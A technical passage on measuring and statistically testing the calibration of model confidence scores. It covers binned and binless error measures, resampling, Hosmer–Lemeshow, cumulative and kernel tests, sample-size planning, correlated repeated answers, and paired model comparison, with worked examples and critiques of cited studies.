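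*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives a more extreme case without bins. If the true probabilities are all different and lie between 1/3 and 2/3, each reported probability is compared with a single mark of 0 or 1, and the truthful model's ECE is at least 1/3. A model that always says 50% has an ECE close to zero once there are enough questions. The paper also proves that, under the calibration measures known before its own, replacing all of a model's reported probabilities with their average never increases the measured error, whatever the marks are.

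Their solution uses only two bins. Choose a cutoff at random between 0 and 1 and split the answers into those below it and the rest. In each group, add up confidence minus mark, then square the total. Add the two squares, divide by n², and average over all possible cutoffs. They call the result the averaged two-bin calibration error, or ATB:

ATB = average over cutoffs of [(sum of P − Y below the cutoff)² + (sum of P − Y at or above it)²]/n²

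Unlike an ordinary squared binned error, ATB doesn't divide by the number of answers in each bin. Dividing would let a model lower its error by merging bins. If the model reports the true probabilities and the answers are independent, the expected square of a group's total is the sum of q(1 − q) over its answers. These sums add up to the same amount however the answers are grouped, so the model gains nothing by regrouping them, and misreporting can only increase the expected sum of squares.

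In the example, the truthful model has an expected ATB of 0.0015. Always saying 80% gives exactly the same value, and always saying 81% gives 0.0016. If the mix of questions is random, rather than exactly 50 of each kind, always saying 80% also gives 0.0016, and telling the truth is strictly best. Averaging over the cutoffs stops errors from canceling, because some cutoffs separate the overconfident answers from the underconfident ones.

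Hartline and colleagues also show that a squared ECE becomes truthful if every bin holds the same number of answers and ties are broken at random, so an evaluator who already uses equal-count bins needs to change little. Truthfulness matters most when a developer trains or selects models to lower the measured error. If the model is fixed and nobody optimized it for the test, an untruthful measure creates no incentive to misreport confidence, though it can still rank an uninformative model above a better one.

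### The case for reporting a size

Measuring the size of the miscalibration helps a user decide whether to rely on an answer. If a model states 90% confidence, she needs to know whether such answers are correct 88% of the time or 70%, and she can't learn that from a test that only shows the model is not perfectly calibrated. With more data, the estimated size converges to a value, whereas a test of perfect calibration eventually rejects every real model. Evaluators can also estimate the size separately for each confidence level or type of question, and weight it to match actual use.

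An ECE reported alone is hard to interpret because it has no reference point. A perfectly calibrated model would get an ECE of about 0.07 from 200 answers in ten bins. An ECE of 0.03 from 10,000 answers is smaller, but it is three times what such a model would get and so is much stronger evidence of miscalibration. A leaderboard that lists both values without sample sizes or bins can lead readers to think the evidence is stronger for the model with 0.07.

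The evaluator can use simulation to estimate the ECE that a calibrated model with the same confidence figures would score on a sample of the same size. She keeps the confidence figures, replaces each mark with a random one that is "correct" with the stated probability, recomputes the ECE, and repeats this a thousand times. The fraction of simulated ECEs at least as large as the observed one gives a p-value for the hypothesis that the model is calibrated. She also needs a second reference point, the largest error that users can tolerate, which depends on how they use the answers.

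## Testing whether the model could be perfectly calibrated

An evaluator who simulates a calibrated model to get a reference point for her model's ECE has already done most of the steps in a statistical test. Meteorologists used such simulations to draw error bars on reliability diagrams, and Vaicenavicius and colleagues turned them into a test of perfect calibration. The test works with any measure of calibration, though people often use it with ECE, as *On the Calibration of Probabilistic Classifier Sets* (2022) notes.

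### The resampling test

The evaluator keeps the model's confidence scores and simulates new marks, counting each answer as correct with probability equal to its confidence. The evaluator does this at least a thousand times, computing the ECE with the same bins each time. The p-value is the fraction of simulated ECEs at least as large as the real one. If the model is calibrated, the real marks follow the same distribution as the simulated ones, so the real ECE should not be unusually large.

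Silva Filho and colleagues give a toy example with 30 cases and three classes. They use classwise ECE, which computes the error for each class separately and averages the results. The model's actual value was 0.1787, and about 16 of 1,000 artificial values exceeded it. The p-value is therefore about 0.016, so a test at the 5% level rejects calibration. With 1,000 draws, this p-value is typically off by about 0.004, which is too little to change the result. A p-value of 0.047 would be so close to 0.05 that the evaluator should run more draws before deciding.

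Vaicenavicius and colleagues also redraw the confidence figures, sampling with replacement from the observed ones, so how often each figure appears varies between artificial samples. Silva Filho and colleagues keep the figures fixed, so every answer stays in its bin. The fixed version is simpler and suits an evaluator with a set list of questions. Both versions draw the marks independently, but real marks may be linked. When ten questions concern the same passage, the model may get all ten wrong if it misreads the passage. Real marks then vary more than artificial ones, and the test rejects calibrated models too often.

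The test can also miss an obvious error. In the earlier example of 200 answers, the model gave 80 answers about 96% confidence but got only 68 of them right. In the other four bins, accuracy was close to confidence. The ECE was 6.6 points, while a calibrated model would average 4.4. About 9% of artificial samples have an ECE of at least 6.6, so a test at the 5% level does not reject calibration. Yet a calibrated model would get 12 or more of those 80 answers wrong in fewer than 1 in 10,000 samples.

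The test misses this because ECE adds up gaps in percentage points, regardless of how precisely the data determine each one. The 120 less confident answers produce 3.7 of the 4.4 points expected from chance, and that noise hides a gap that would be unmistakable on its own.

### Why the smaller error can be the one rejected

Each model has its own set of artificial ECEs, so the same measured error can be typical for one model and very unlikely for another. With 200 answers in ten equal bins, chance alone produces an average ECE of about 0.03 for a model that is always about 97% sure and 0.09 for one that is always 50% sure. Suppose the evaluator measures 0.06 for the first model and 0.08 for the second. The first result is about twice the chance average and has a p-value well below 0.01, so the test rejects perfect calibration for that model even though its measured error is smaller. The second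 result is slightly below the chance average, so the test does not reject perfect calibration for that model.

Vaicenavicius and colleagues give an even simpler example of unequal bias, with one case and one bin. A perfect classifier assigns 100% to the right class and has a measured error of zero. A classifier that always assigns 50% to each of two classes is also calibrated if the classes are equally common, but its measured error is 0.5 whichever class occurs.

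Lee and colleagues found reversals in real image classifiers. They recalibrated two networks, ResNet 50 and VGG-19, by the same method and tested both on 8,000 images. Their test rejected ResNet 50, which had an ECE of 0.62%, but not VGG-19, which had an ECE of 1.13%. They emphasize a less convincing example, in which one recalibrated version of ResNet 56 was rejected with an ECE of 1.57% and another was not rejected with an ECE of 1.84%. These two versions went through different tests because the first output only a limited set of values.

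A reversal means that the evidence against perfect calibration is stronger for the rejected model, not necessarily that this model is worse calibrated. To compare two models' calibration, the evaluator has to test the difference between their errors, because a test of perfect calibration can easily reject one model and not the other even when both have the same true error.

### The Hosmer–Lemeshow test

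The Hosmer–Lemeshow test avoids the weakness of ECE by dividing each gap by its expected noise. The evaluator sorts the answers by confidence into G groups, usually ten of equal size. In each group she counts the correct answers, O, and the wrong ones, O′. The expected number of correct answers, E, is the sum of the confidence figures, and the expected number of wrong ones, E′, is the rest of the group. Then

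H = sum over groups of [(O − E)²/E + (O′ − E′)²/E′]

If the model is calibrated, H roughly follows a chi-square distribution, a standard curve for sums of squared chance fluctuations. The distribution's average equals its number of "degrees of freedom", which here is G.

In the group with 96% confidence, a calibrated model would average 3.2 wrong answers, but this model gave 12. That group adds about 25 to H and the other four add about 1, for a total of 26.4. A calibrated model would average 5. The p-value is below 0.001, so this test rejects the hypothesis that the model is calibrated, which the ECE test did not reject on the same sample.

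*A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test* (Henzi, Puke and colleagues, 2022) points out that the test has G degrees of freedom, where G is the number of groups, only if the model was not fitted to the test data. Otherwise it has G − 2. Testing a language model on new questions therefore requires G, but much software uses G − 2 because it assumes the model was fitted to the same data. With ten groups, this mistake would reject a calibrated model about 11% of the time instead of 5%.

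The chi-square curve also gives unreliable p-values when a group has very few expected errors. Silva Filho and colleagues apply a three-class version of the test to their 30 toy cases and get a statistic of 25.3 and a p-value of 0.0003. But 16.9 of the 25.3 comes from a single cell with 0.4 expected cases and 3 observed ones. They say that the example is only illustrative and that the test needs more than about 400 cases. The evaluator can avoid this problem by computing H on artificial marks, as in the resampling test, and using those values instead of the chi-square curve.

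The main complaint is that the result depends on how the predictions are grouped. Errors can cancel inside a group, as they do inside an ECE bin, and moving one boundary can reveal them. Henzi and colleagues tested predictions of credit card defaults in Taiwan with several reasonable groupings. For one prediction method the p-values ranged from 0 to 0.91, so a researcher who picked the grouping after seeing the results could have reached almost any verdict.

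Another test replaces the groups with a series of bets. A skeptic starts with $1 and, before each answer is marked, states her own probability q that it is right. If the model's confidence is P, her money is multiplied by q/P when the answer is right and by (1 − q)/(1 − P) when it is wrong. If the model is calibrated, no strategy makes money on average, so she has at most a 5% chance of finishing with $20 or more. Suppose she had decided beforehand to use q = 90% for the 80 answers with 96% confidence. Each right answer would multiply her money by 0.94 and each wrong one by 2.5, so with 68 right and 12 wrong she would finish with about $740. The actual method chooses q from earlier answers, assuming that accuracy does not fall as confidence rises. The evaluator can keep adding new answers without invalidating the test, but in simulations it detected miscalibration less often than the ordinary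 Hosmer–Lemeshow test.

The Hosmer–Lemeshow test remains the default despite its faults. In *Benchmarking Goodness-of-Fit and Calibration Algorithms for Logistic Regression Classifiers*, Ebrahim and El-Kotory (2026) say this is largely because statistical software includes it. They compared more than twenty tests in simulations, with 10,000 repetitions per scenario, and found five that were consistently more powerful. They tested logistic regressions on the same data used to fit them, so the ranking may not hold for a language model answering new questions.

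### Tests that need no groups

The oldest approach is to fit a simple correction to the model's confidence and test whether it is needed. With logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), the correction is

logit(true rate) = α + β × logit(P)

A calibrated model has intercept α = 0 and slope β = 1. A slope below 1 means the confidence figures are too extreme. Testing for these values is powerful when α and β describe the error well, but it can miss a calibration curve that crosses the diagonal several times.

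Spiegelhalter's test, which comes from the Brier score, is also widely used. It adds up (Y − P)(1 − 2P) over all answers and divides by how much that sum would typically vary by chance. Answers with confidence near 0% or 100% get the most weight and answers at exactly 50% get none, so errors at 50% cannot make the test reject, however large they are. Errors in opposite directions at 90% and 95% also largely cancel in the sum.

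Cumulative tests look for errors that build up over a range of confidence levels. *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* sorts the answers from least to most confident and computes a running total:

C_k = (1/n) × sum of (Y_i − P_i) over the first k answers

On a graph of C_k against k/n, the slope over any stretch is the accuracy minus the confidence there. The graph slopes downward where the model is overconfident and stays roughly flat where it is calibrated. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the graph's greatest distance from zero. The Kuiper statistic is the graph's highest point minus its lowest, counting the starting point at zero. It equals the largest total error over any unbroken range of confidence.

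To judge either statistic, the evaluator divides it by

σ = √(sum of P_i(1 − P_i))/n

In large samples from a calibrated model, the statistic averages about 1.25 for Kolmogorov–Smirnov and 1.60 for Kuiper. A 5% test rejects calibration above roughly 2.24 and 2.50, respectively. Neither test requires choosing bins or widths. If many answers share the same confidence, however, an evaluator should read the graph only at the end of each tied block, because the order of answers within a block is arbitrary and affects the path.

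The paper applies the method to an image classifier, ResNet18, on 1.28 million images. The classifier assigned at least 97% confidence to a third of them, and the graph showed that it was well calibrated on that third. This was harder to see in the binned plots. All the images came from the standard training set, so the result is little evidence of how well calibrated the classifier is on new images.

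Cumulative tests are good at detecting a long run of errors in one direction but poor at detecting errors that alternate in direction. If a model's confidence averages about 80% and it is overconfident by 10 points throughout, the Kuiper statistic approaches 0.10, and about 100 answers are enough for it to exceed the cutoff. If the model instead alternates between being overconfident by 10 points in one narrow strip of confidence and underconfident by 10 in the next, with 1% of answers in each strip, its ECE is the same, but the errors in neighboring strips cancel in the running total. The statistic then approaches only 0.001, and the evaluator would need about a million answers to detect the miscalibration.

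Kernel tests compare answers in pairs. Widmann, Lindsten and Zachariah (2019), in *Calibration tests in multi-class classification*, developed them for classifiers that spread probability over many options, where most bins would be empty. For a single confidence figure, the statistic is

average over pairs i ≠ j of (Y_i − P_i)(Y_j − P_j) × k(P_i, P_j)

The kernel k is a weight that is largest when two confidence levels are close. If the model is calibrated, the products average zero. If it is overconfident around 90%, the differences there tend to be negative, so their products tend to be positive. The evaluator doesn't have to estimate the calibration curve, an advantage that Widmann and colleagues stress in their later paper, but must choose the kernel's width. A wide kernel is sensitive to broad errors but averages out narrow ones, while a narrow kernel can find narrow errors but is noisier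 because it uses fewer pairs. Because the statistic has no natural unit, researchers usually report its p-value.

The choice of test matters a great deal in practice. These are approximate p-values for the same 200 answers, treating every answer in a bin as having the bin's mean confidence:

| Test | p-value | 5% test |
|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | roughly 0.5 | does not reject |
| Signed gap | 0.30 | does not reject |
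| Kuiper | roughly 0.2 | does not reject |
| ECE with resampling | 0.09 | does not reject |
| Spiegelhalter | 0.02 | rejects |
| Hosmer–Lemeshow, five groups | below 0.001 | rejects |

The error in this sample comes mostly from a group of very confident answers, which favors tests that give such answers extra weight. A different error would favor different tests. If the model had been about five points overconfident in every bin, with 10, 12, 28, 32 and 73 correct answers, the signed gap would reject calibration (p = 0.04) but Hosmer–Lemeshow would not (p = 0.24). Ebrahim and El-Kotory make the same point about the tests they compare, and recommend using several together with a calibration curve. If the evaluator uses several tests, she should choose them in advance and lower the significance level of each, or she will reject calibrated models too often.

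### Why some miscalibration is undetectable

Lee and colleagues proved that no test can catch every kind of miscalibration if all we know about a model is that its calibration curve is continuous. For any test that wrongly rejects calibrated models at most 5% of the time, and for any number of answers, there are models with an ECE of at least 0.1 that the test misses about 95% of the time. For those models, the test does no better than rejecting 5% of models at random.

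For example, suppose a model's confidence is spread finely around 80%, so that no two answers have exactly the same figure, and that this range is divided into a million tiny strips. The model is right 90% of the time in every other strip and 70% of the time in the strips between them, so it is off by 10 points everywhere. But a given answer is equally likely to come from either kind of strip, so its chance of being right is 80%, exactly as if the model were calibrated. An evaluator could detect the pattern only by comparing answers from the same strip, and 1,000 answers contain on average only 0.5 such pairs. More answers would reveal this pattern, but however many the evaluator collected, a pattern with narrower strips could still go undetected.

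*Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* also correctly claims that cumulative tests can detect any miscalibration given enough answers. The two results are consistent because the number of answers needed depends on the curve, and no single number is enough for all curves. The evaluator doesn't know which curve she has, so she can't tell how many answers would be enough.

The undetectable errors also matter little in practice. A user who reads whole percentages can't distinguish neighboring strips, and rounding the model's confidence would merge the strips and make the model calibrated. So the model's distance from calibration is tiny, even though its ECE is large. The theorem is a stronger objection to using ECE to define error for finely graded confidence than to testing.

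To rule out such curves, Lee and colleagues assume that the gap between accuracy and confidence changes smoothly. In the simplest version, for any two confidence levels p and p′,

|gap(p) − gap(p′)| ≤ L × |p − p′|^s

where L is a constant and s, between 0 and 1, measures smoothness. (For s above 1 the condition applies to the slope of the gap or to higher derivatives.) With s = 1 and L = 2, for example, the gap can change by at most 2 points when confidence changes by 1 point. Under this condition, the smallest error that a test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to

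n^(−2s/(4s + 1))

Halving the smallest error the test can detect takes about 5.7 times as many answers when s = 1 and eight times as many when s = 1/2. Four times as many would be enough if the evaluator knew the shape of the error in advance.

Their test, T-Cal, reaches this limit. For a single confidence figure, its statistic is a version of the debiased squared error:

T = sum over bins of (n_b/n) × [(conf_b − acc_b)² − (1/n_b²) × sum of (Y_i − P_i)² in the bin]

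T averages exactly zero for a calibrated model. Without the subtracted term, the statistic can be smaller on average for a miscalibrated model than for a calibrated one, and Lee and colleagues construct an example. Their miscalibrated model's true rates are closer to 0 or 1 than its confidence, so its marks vary less, and this drop in noise lowers the statistic more than the miscalibration raises it.

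The best number of bins depends on s. With s = 1 and 10,000 answers, T-Cal uses 39 bins. Since nobody knows s for a real model, an adaptive version runs the test with 2 bins, then 4, 8 and so on up to very fine bins, and rejects the hypothesis of perfect calibration if any of these tests does. For 10,000 answers, it runs about two dozen tests and divides the 5% significance level among them.

In simulations with up to 10,000 answers and rapidly oscillating curves, T-Cal missed far fewer miscalibrated models than an ECE test with a fixed number of bins or a test of the slope and intercept. More data did not help those two tests, because the oscillations were narrower than the bins and had no overall slope. But these curves are close to the worst case for the other tests, and T-Cal was given the correct smoothness. A slope and intercept test would probably need fewer answers to detect ordinary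 overconfidence, which is what most studies of language models report.

T-Cal's guarantee of detecting calibration errors also assumes that confidence is spread fairly evenly from 0 to 1. Language models often give most of their answers more than 80% confidence, so this guarantee may not apply to them, but the limit on false rejections still does.

Lee and colleagues then tested nine image classifiers on three standard image collections and rejected the hypothesis of perfect calibration for all nine as trained. They also recalibrated each classifier in five ways and rejected the hypothesis for 33 of the 45 resulting versions, including one with an ECE of only 0.46% on 40,000 images. The count of 33 may be somewhat inflated, because they mention a 5% cutoff for each number of bins in describing these experiments. If they did not divide that 5% among the tests, they would have rejected more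 than 5% of perfectly calibrated models.

The smoothness problem does not arise for models that state only round numbers, because the curve has no values between those numbers. The evaluator can run an exact binomial test on each number, as with the seven correct answers out of ten. With five numbers, testing each at the 1% level keeps the overall rate of false rejections at or below 5%. Lee and colleagues use binomial tests for the recalibrated versions that output a limited set of values. Numbers that the model rarely uses remain hard to test, and the smoothness problem returns for confidence taken from token probabilities, which is finely graded.

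### Turning rejections into a percentage

*TCE* tries to combine statistical testing with a measure of error size. Its test-based calibration error is the percentage of confidence values that a binomial test rejects. The test checks each value against how many of the answers in its bin are correct.

The reason for using a test is that ECE treats equal gaps in percentage points alike. A forecast of 0.01% for something that happens 1% of the time is off by less than one percentage point but is too low by a factor of 100. In a simulation with 6,000 test cases, a calibrated model of a common event had an ECE of 0.014, while a model that predicted about 1% for an event that never happened in the test data had a lower ECE of 0.009. The test-based error ranked them correctly, at 7% for the first model and 96% for the second. On a real set of web pages where the target class was rare, logistic regression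 had an ECE of 0.0044, which looks excellent, but the binomial test rejected 40% of its predictions. The same concern applies to a language model that gives 99.9% confidence and is right 99% of the time, since it makes ten times as many errors as its confidence implies.

However, the percentage doesn't measure how large the errors are, and it depends on the amount of data. For a model that gives every answer 90% confidence, the test-based error is 0% if 88 of 100 answers are correct and 100% if 8,800 of 10,000 are, even though accuracy is two percentage points below confidence in both cases.

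Wide bins can also make the test reject correct confidence levels. Suppose a calibrated model gives 600 answers with confidence between 45% and 55%, and half are right. The binomial test compares each confidence level with the bin's average accuracy of 50% and rejects those near 45% and 55%. This may help explain why the calibrated model in the simulation had a test-based error of 7%, or 11% with different bins, when false rejections alone should give about 5%. The test-based error is useful as a warning about rare events and very high confidence, but it is closer to a summary of many p-values than to a measure of how large the miscalibration is.

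### The case for testing and the main objection

A test checks whether chance could have produced the error, which an estimate of the error's size doesn't show. The resampling test also takes little compute and doesn't require the evaluator to decide how much miscalibration is acceptable.

Testing can uncover calibration problems that overall scores miss. Vaicenavicius and colleagues tracked the log-likelihood of LeNet, a small network, as it learned to recognize handwritten digits. Log-likelihood, like the Brier score, rewards accuracy and calibration together. The resampling test quite consistently rejected perfect calibration for the versions with the best log-likelihood. A developer who chose a version by that score alone would not have seen that its confidence was off.

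The main objection is still that models are almost never exactly calibrated, so a rejection may show little more than that the sample was large. Lee and colleagues likewise do not expect a model trained on finite data to be perfectly calibrated.

Failing to reject perfect calibration is no more informative by itself. The sample may be too small, or the test may be insensitive to the kind of error present, as were the four tests that passed the 200 answers above. All these tests also use only confidence figures and marks, so they can't detect overconfidence on some subjects that cancels out underconfidence on others at each confidence level.

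Lee and colleagues distinguish not rejecting calibration from accepting it, although their tables print "accept" for every model that passes. They add that one may use such a model as if it were calibrated until contrary evidence appears. This is reasonable for research, but it is a bad rule for approving a model because it favors whoever collects the least evidence. Under this rule, a developer who graded ten answers at 90% confidence and found seven correct could still treat the model as calibrated. A test with the hypotheses reversed would require the developer to show that the error is small.

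## Deciding how many questions are enough

A test that does not reject calibration is informative only if it had a good chance of detecting a calibration error large enough to matter. The evaluator can calculate that chance, called the test's power, before grading any answers, and use it to decide how many questions she needs.

### One confidence level

Suppose again that a model gives every answer 90% confidence. The evaluator plans a two-sided 5% test, which rejects calibration if accuracy is too far from 90% in either direction. She wants an 80% chance of rejecting if the model's true accuracy is 85%.

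If the model is calibrated, the fraction correct among n answers typically fluctuates around 90% by √(0.9 × 0.1/n), or 0.300/√n. The test rejects when the fraction is more than 1.96 times that distance from 90%. If the true rate is 85%, the fraction fluctuates around 85% by 0.357/√n, and in 80% of samples it is no higher than 85% plus 0.84 times that amount. The 5-point gap therefore has to cover both distances:

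0.05 = 1.96 × 0.300/√n + 0.84 × 0.357/√n

This gives an n of about 316. In general, for confidence p and true rate c,

n = [1.96 × √(p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(c(1 − c))]² / (p − c)²

| True rate at 90% confidence | Gap | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 points | about 86 |
| 85% | 5 points | about 316 |
| 88% | 2 points | about 1,855 |
| 89% | 1 point | about 7,250 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many answers. Chance fluctuations are largest near 50% and shrink toward 100%, so about 980 answers are enough to distinguish 99% confidence from 98% accuracy, while a 5-point gap at 60% confidence takes about 760. Raising the test's power from 80% to 90% would increase the 316 answers to about 437.

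The evaluator can also use the formula in reverse to find the smallest overconfidence that a finished test had an 80% chance of detecting. For answers given at 90% confidence, this minimum is about 9 percentage points with 100 answers, 2.7 with 1,000 and just under 1 with 10,000. Anyone who reports that a test found no significant miscalibration should also report this minimum, because with only 100 answers at 90% confidence, a model that is right 85% of the time would pass more often than not.

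### Many confidence levels

Most models use more than one confidence level, and an error at one level may not occur at the others. Suppose a model uses five levels and the evaluator wants to catch 5 points of overconfidence at any of them. She tests each level at 1% significance to keep the overall chance of a false rejection at or below 5%, which changes the 1.96 in the formula to 2.58. The total number of questions she needs depends on how often the model uses each level.

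| Stated confidence | Share of answers | Answers needed at this level | Total answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 25% | 265 | 1,060 |
| 90% | 40% | 461 | 1,150 |
| 80% | 20% | 778 | 3,890 |
| 70% | 10% | 1,001 | 10,010 |
| 60% | 5% | 1,130 | 22,600 |

A check that took 316 answers for a model with one confidence level now takes about 22,600, mostly because the model rarely says 60%.

The evaluator needs far fewer answers if she only wants to know whether the model is overconfident overall. If it is overconfident by 5 percentage points at every confidence level, she needs about 380 answers to test the signed gap between confidence and accuracy, because that test pools all the answers. But the test will miss overconfidence at some levels if underconfidence at others cancels it out.

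If grading is the main expense, she can also use the model's confidence to choose which answers to grade. She runs the model on 22,600 questions, records its confidence in each answer, and grades only as many answers at each confidence level as the table requires, about 3,600 in all. This doesn't bias the result at any level, because calibration compares confidence with accuracy separately at each level. To calculate an ECE or a signed gap, she has to weight each level by its share of the original 22,600 questions.

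### Small errors and very large samples

Even a very large sample may not reveal a very small error. In *Universal Inference for Testing Calibration and Specification of Mean Estimates*, Delong and Wüthrich (2025) measured the power of calibration tests on simulated car insurance data. Each driver had a true rate between 0.02 and 0.25 claims a year. They created miscalibrated estimates by moving every driver's rate toward the average of 0.075, by 10% for a small error, 20% for a medium one and 30% for a strong one. Then they drew 1,000 samples of each size and ran a likelihood ratio test, which checks whether corrected estimates fit the claims much better than the original ones.

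The test reliably detected the strong error in samples of more than 10,000 drivers. It detected the small error only about 60% of the time, even with 50,000 drivers.

The small error was typically about 0.003 claims a year, comparable to 0.3 percentage points of confidence. The formula for a single confidence level gives a similar result, about 49,000 answers to detect a 0.3-point gap at 90% confidence with 60% power. A chatbot's user would hardly care about 0.3 points, but an insurer might, because the riskiest drivers, with a true rate of 0.25 claims a year, would be estimated at 0.2325 and pay about 7% too little.

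Delong and Wüthrich also tried a method that needs no simulation to set its cutoff. It learns a correction from half of the data and bets on that correction in the other half, as the skeptic bets against a model's confidence. It wrongly rejected calibrated estimates about a tenth as often as its significance level allowed, but it also had less power, especially in small samples. They recommend the likelihood ratio test for small samples.

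With a large sample, a test can also reject a model over trivial errors. Kramer and Zimmerman (2007), in *Assessing the calibration of mortality benchmarks in critical care*, applied the Hosmer–Lemeshow test to simulated sets of 5,000, 10,000 and 50,000 intensive care patients. The two smaller sizes were about what the developers of older mortality models had used, and the largest was typical of newer models. They conclude that a significant result doesn't necessarily mean that a model is suspect or not useful. They advise readers to consider the number of patients as well, and to compare the observed and predicted death rates in each tenth of the patients.

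Suppose a language model's confidence is always close to 90%, and it is right one percentage point less often than its confidence implies. With ten groups, the Hosmer–Lemeshow test would reject calibration in about 30% of samples of 5,000 answers, 60% of samples of 10,000 and nearly all samples of 50,000.

Harrison, Lone and colleagues (2014) found something similar with real patients. In *External validation of the intensive care national audit & research centre (ICNARC)*, they checked a British model of hospital deaths on 23,269 admissions to Scottish critical care units, running the test on each year separately and on all three years together.

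| Admissions | Hosmer–Lemeshow statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 7,396 (2007) | 3.5 | 0.97 |
| 7,994 (2008) | 12.7 | 0.24 |
| 7,879 (2009) | 10.8 | 0.37 |
| 23,269 (all three years) | 18.8 | 0.043 |

The test did not reject the model in any single year but did on the combined data, even though the predicted death rate (30.1%) was close to the actual rate (29.7%). The p-value of 0.043 is weak evidence against the model.

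The evaluator can convert such a statistic into a rough error size. With ten groups, a calibrated model's statistic averages 10, so the excess here is 8.8. The evaluator multiplies the excess by the average of p(1 − p), about 0.14 for these patients, divides by the number of patients and takes the square root. The result is a typical gap of about 0.7 percentage points. An older model, APACHE II, had a statistic of 214 on nearly the same patients, which corresponds to a gap of almost 4 points. The test rejected both models at the 5% level, but only APACHE II's error would worry many doctors.

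### Several answers to one question

These sample sizes assume the answers are independent. They often aren't, because evaluators ask each question several times. If the model misunderstands a question, it will probably get most of its attempts wrong, so a second attempt adds less information than a new question would.

Suppose the evaluator collects K answers to each question, and the correlation between the marks of two answers to the same question is ρ. The variance of the overall fraction correct is then 1 + (K − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent answers, so

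effective number of answers = n / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

With five answers per question and a correlation of 0.5, the denominator is 3, so a thousand answers to 200 questions give about as much information as single answers to 333 different questions. At this correlation, 200 questions can never give more information than 400 independent answers, however many times the model attempts each question.

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. Take the earlier example of a model that always answers 80% of questions correctly and has a 50% chance on each of the rest. If it gives every answer 90% confidence, the correlation between two attempts at the same question is 0.44. (If its confidence instead matched its success rate on every question, independent attempts would deviate from that confidence independently and the loss of information would disappear.)

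Ignoring the correlation between answers to the same question leads to more false rejections. If a calibrated model answers each of 200 questions five times, and answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.5, a 5% test that treats all 1,000 answers as independent will reject the model about 26% of the time.

*Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) shows that kernel tests have this problem too. These tests multiply Y − P for one answer by Y − P for another, and rely on the products averaging zero when the model is calibrated. But two answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together, so the product for such a pair is positive on average even if the model is calibrated. With 1,000 answers at 90% confidence, the simplest version of the statistic would average 0.00018 instead of zero, which is larger than the chance fluctuation of about 0.00013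 that an ordinary test allows for.

Their solution is to treat the question, or prompt, as the unit. They compare answers only across different questions:

T = average over pairs of different questions of [average over their answers of (Y − P)(Y′ − P′) × k]

Here k is again the kernel, which can take account of the question's content as well as the confidence, so the test can also check for errors in hidden subgroups. To estimate how much T varies by chance, they subtract the average contribution from each question's contribution, multiply the result by a random number from a normal distribution, and recompute T. They repeat this many times. All the answers to a question share one random number, so they are treated as a group.

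In seven simulated settings with calibrated scores, the test rejected between 4.9% and 5.9% of the time at the 5% level, about as often as it should. In another setting, where the features came from a trained model, it rejected 126 of 2,000 calibrated samples (6.3%), slightly more than it should. The guarantee becomes exact only as the number of questions grows, so the test is less trustworthy with a few dozen.

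For the signed gap, the evaluator can make the same correction in a spreadsheet. For each question, she averages confidence minus mark over the five answers, then divides the standard deviation of the 200 averages by √200. In the example, this gives a standard error of about 1.6 points, compared with 0.9 if she treated the 1,000 answers as independent.

### Rerunning the same questions

Some researchers run a model several times on the same questions and use the spread of the results as an error bar. This error bar measures the random variation in the model's answers but not the variation from the choice of questions, which matters to anyone who wants to apply the result to other questions.

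Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, the correlation between attempts at the same question is 0.5, and the evaluator has 200 questions. The choice of questions typically moves the measured accuracy by 1.5 points, and randomness in a single run moves it by another 1.5. Averaging ten runs cuts the randomness to about 0.5 points but doesn't reduce the effect of the choice of questions. An error bar based only on the reruns would therefore be 0.5 points when the real uncertainty is 1.6, and it would be zero for a model that always repeats its answers.

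Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) used reruns in this way in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*. They wrote 47 trick questions and tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, on them three times at each of four levels of reasoning. The error bars show the variation between runs.

| Reasoning requested | Reported ECE | Signed gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.044 ± 0.015 | +49.3 | 46% |
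| Two or three sentences | 0.104 ± 0.034 | +24.9 | 73% |
| Step by step | 0.050 ± 0.049 | +33.6 | 65% |
| Several approaches, with checks | 0.015 ± 0.005 | +24.5 | 74% |

They take the ECE column as a sign that a little reasoning can make calibration worse, but they don't claim statistical significance. They also warn that only 574 of the study's 1,368 responses were usable. If the model tended to give unusable replies when it was unsure, the usable ones would make it look more overconfident than it is.

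The ECE column has a more basic problem. ECE can't be smaller than the size of the signed gap, because errors in opposite directions cancel in the signed gap but add up in ECE. With a signed gap of 49 points, the ECE must be at least 0.49, but the paper reports 0.044. The reported values can't follow the paper's own formula. The signed gaps suggest the opposite conclusion, that the model was most overconfident when it did not reason at all. Its mean confidence stayed between 95% and 99% at all four levels, so the changes in the signed gap came mostly from changes in accuracy. But with only 47 questions and so many missing replies, this pattern needs confirmation on a larger set.

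### Comparing two models

An evaluator who compares two models should give both the same questions and analyze the differences question by question. A question that is hard for both models worsens both scores, and subtracting one score from the other removes much of that shared effect.

The two calibrated models from earlier, one that always states 80% and one that states 95% or 65%, have expected Brier scores of 0.160 and 0.1375. If they give the same answers and differ only in confidence, the evaluator needs about 190 shared questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If she tested each model on its own random set, she would need about 1,480 questions per model.

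The same example shows why overlapping confidence intervals don't settle whether two models differ. With 400 shared questions, the 95% interval would run from about 0.137 to 0.184 for the first model and from 0.119 to 0.157 for the second. These intervals overlap considerably, but the interval for the difference runs from about 0.012 to 0.033, well above zero. The evaluator has to calculate the interval for the difference unless the two 95% intervals are completely separate, in which case the difference is significant at the 5% level.

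The Brier score is an average over questions, so an evaluator comparing two models can subtract one model's score from the other's on each question. ECE is not a simple average, so she needs a paired bootstrap instead. She draws as many questions as she has, at random and with replacement, and keeps both models' answers for each one. She then recomputes both ECEs, records the difference, and repeats the process at least a thousand times. If the interval containing the middle 95% of the differences excludes zero, she can conclude that the measured ECEs differ by more than chance.

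In a permutation test, the evaluator flips a coin for each question and swaps the two models' results if it comes up heads. If the models are interchangeable, the swaps make no systematic difference. She repeats this many times, and the p-value is the fraction of shuffled data sets in which the ECEs differ at least as much as in the real data.

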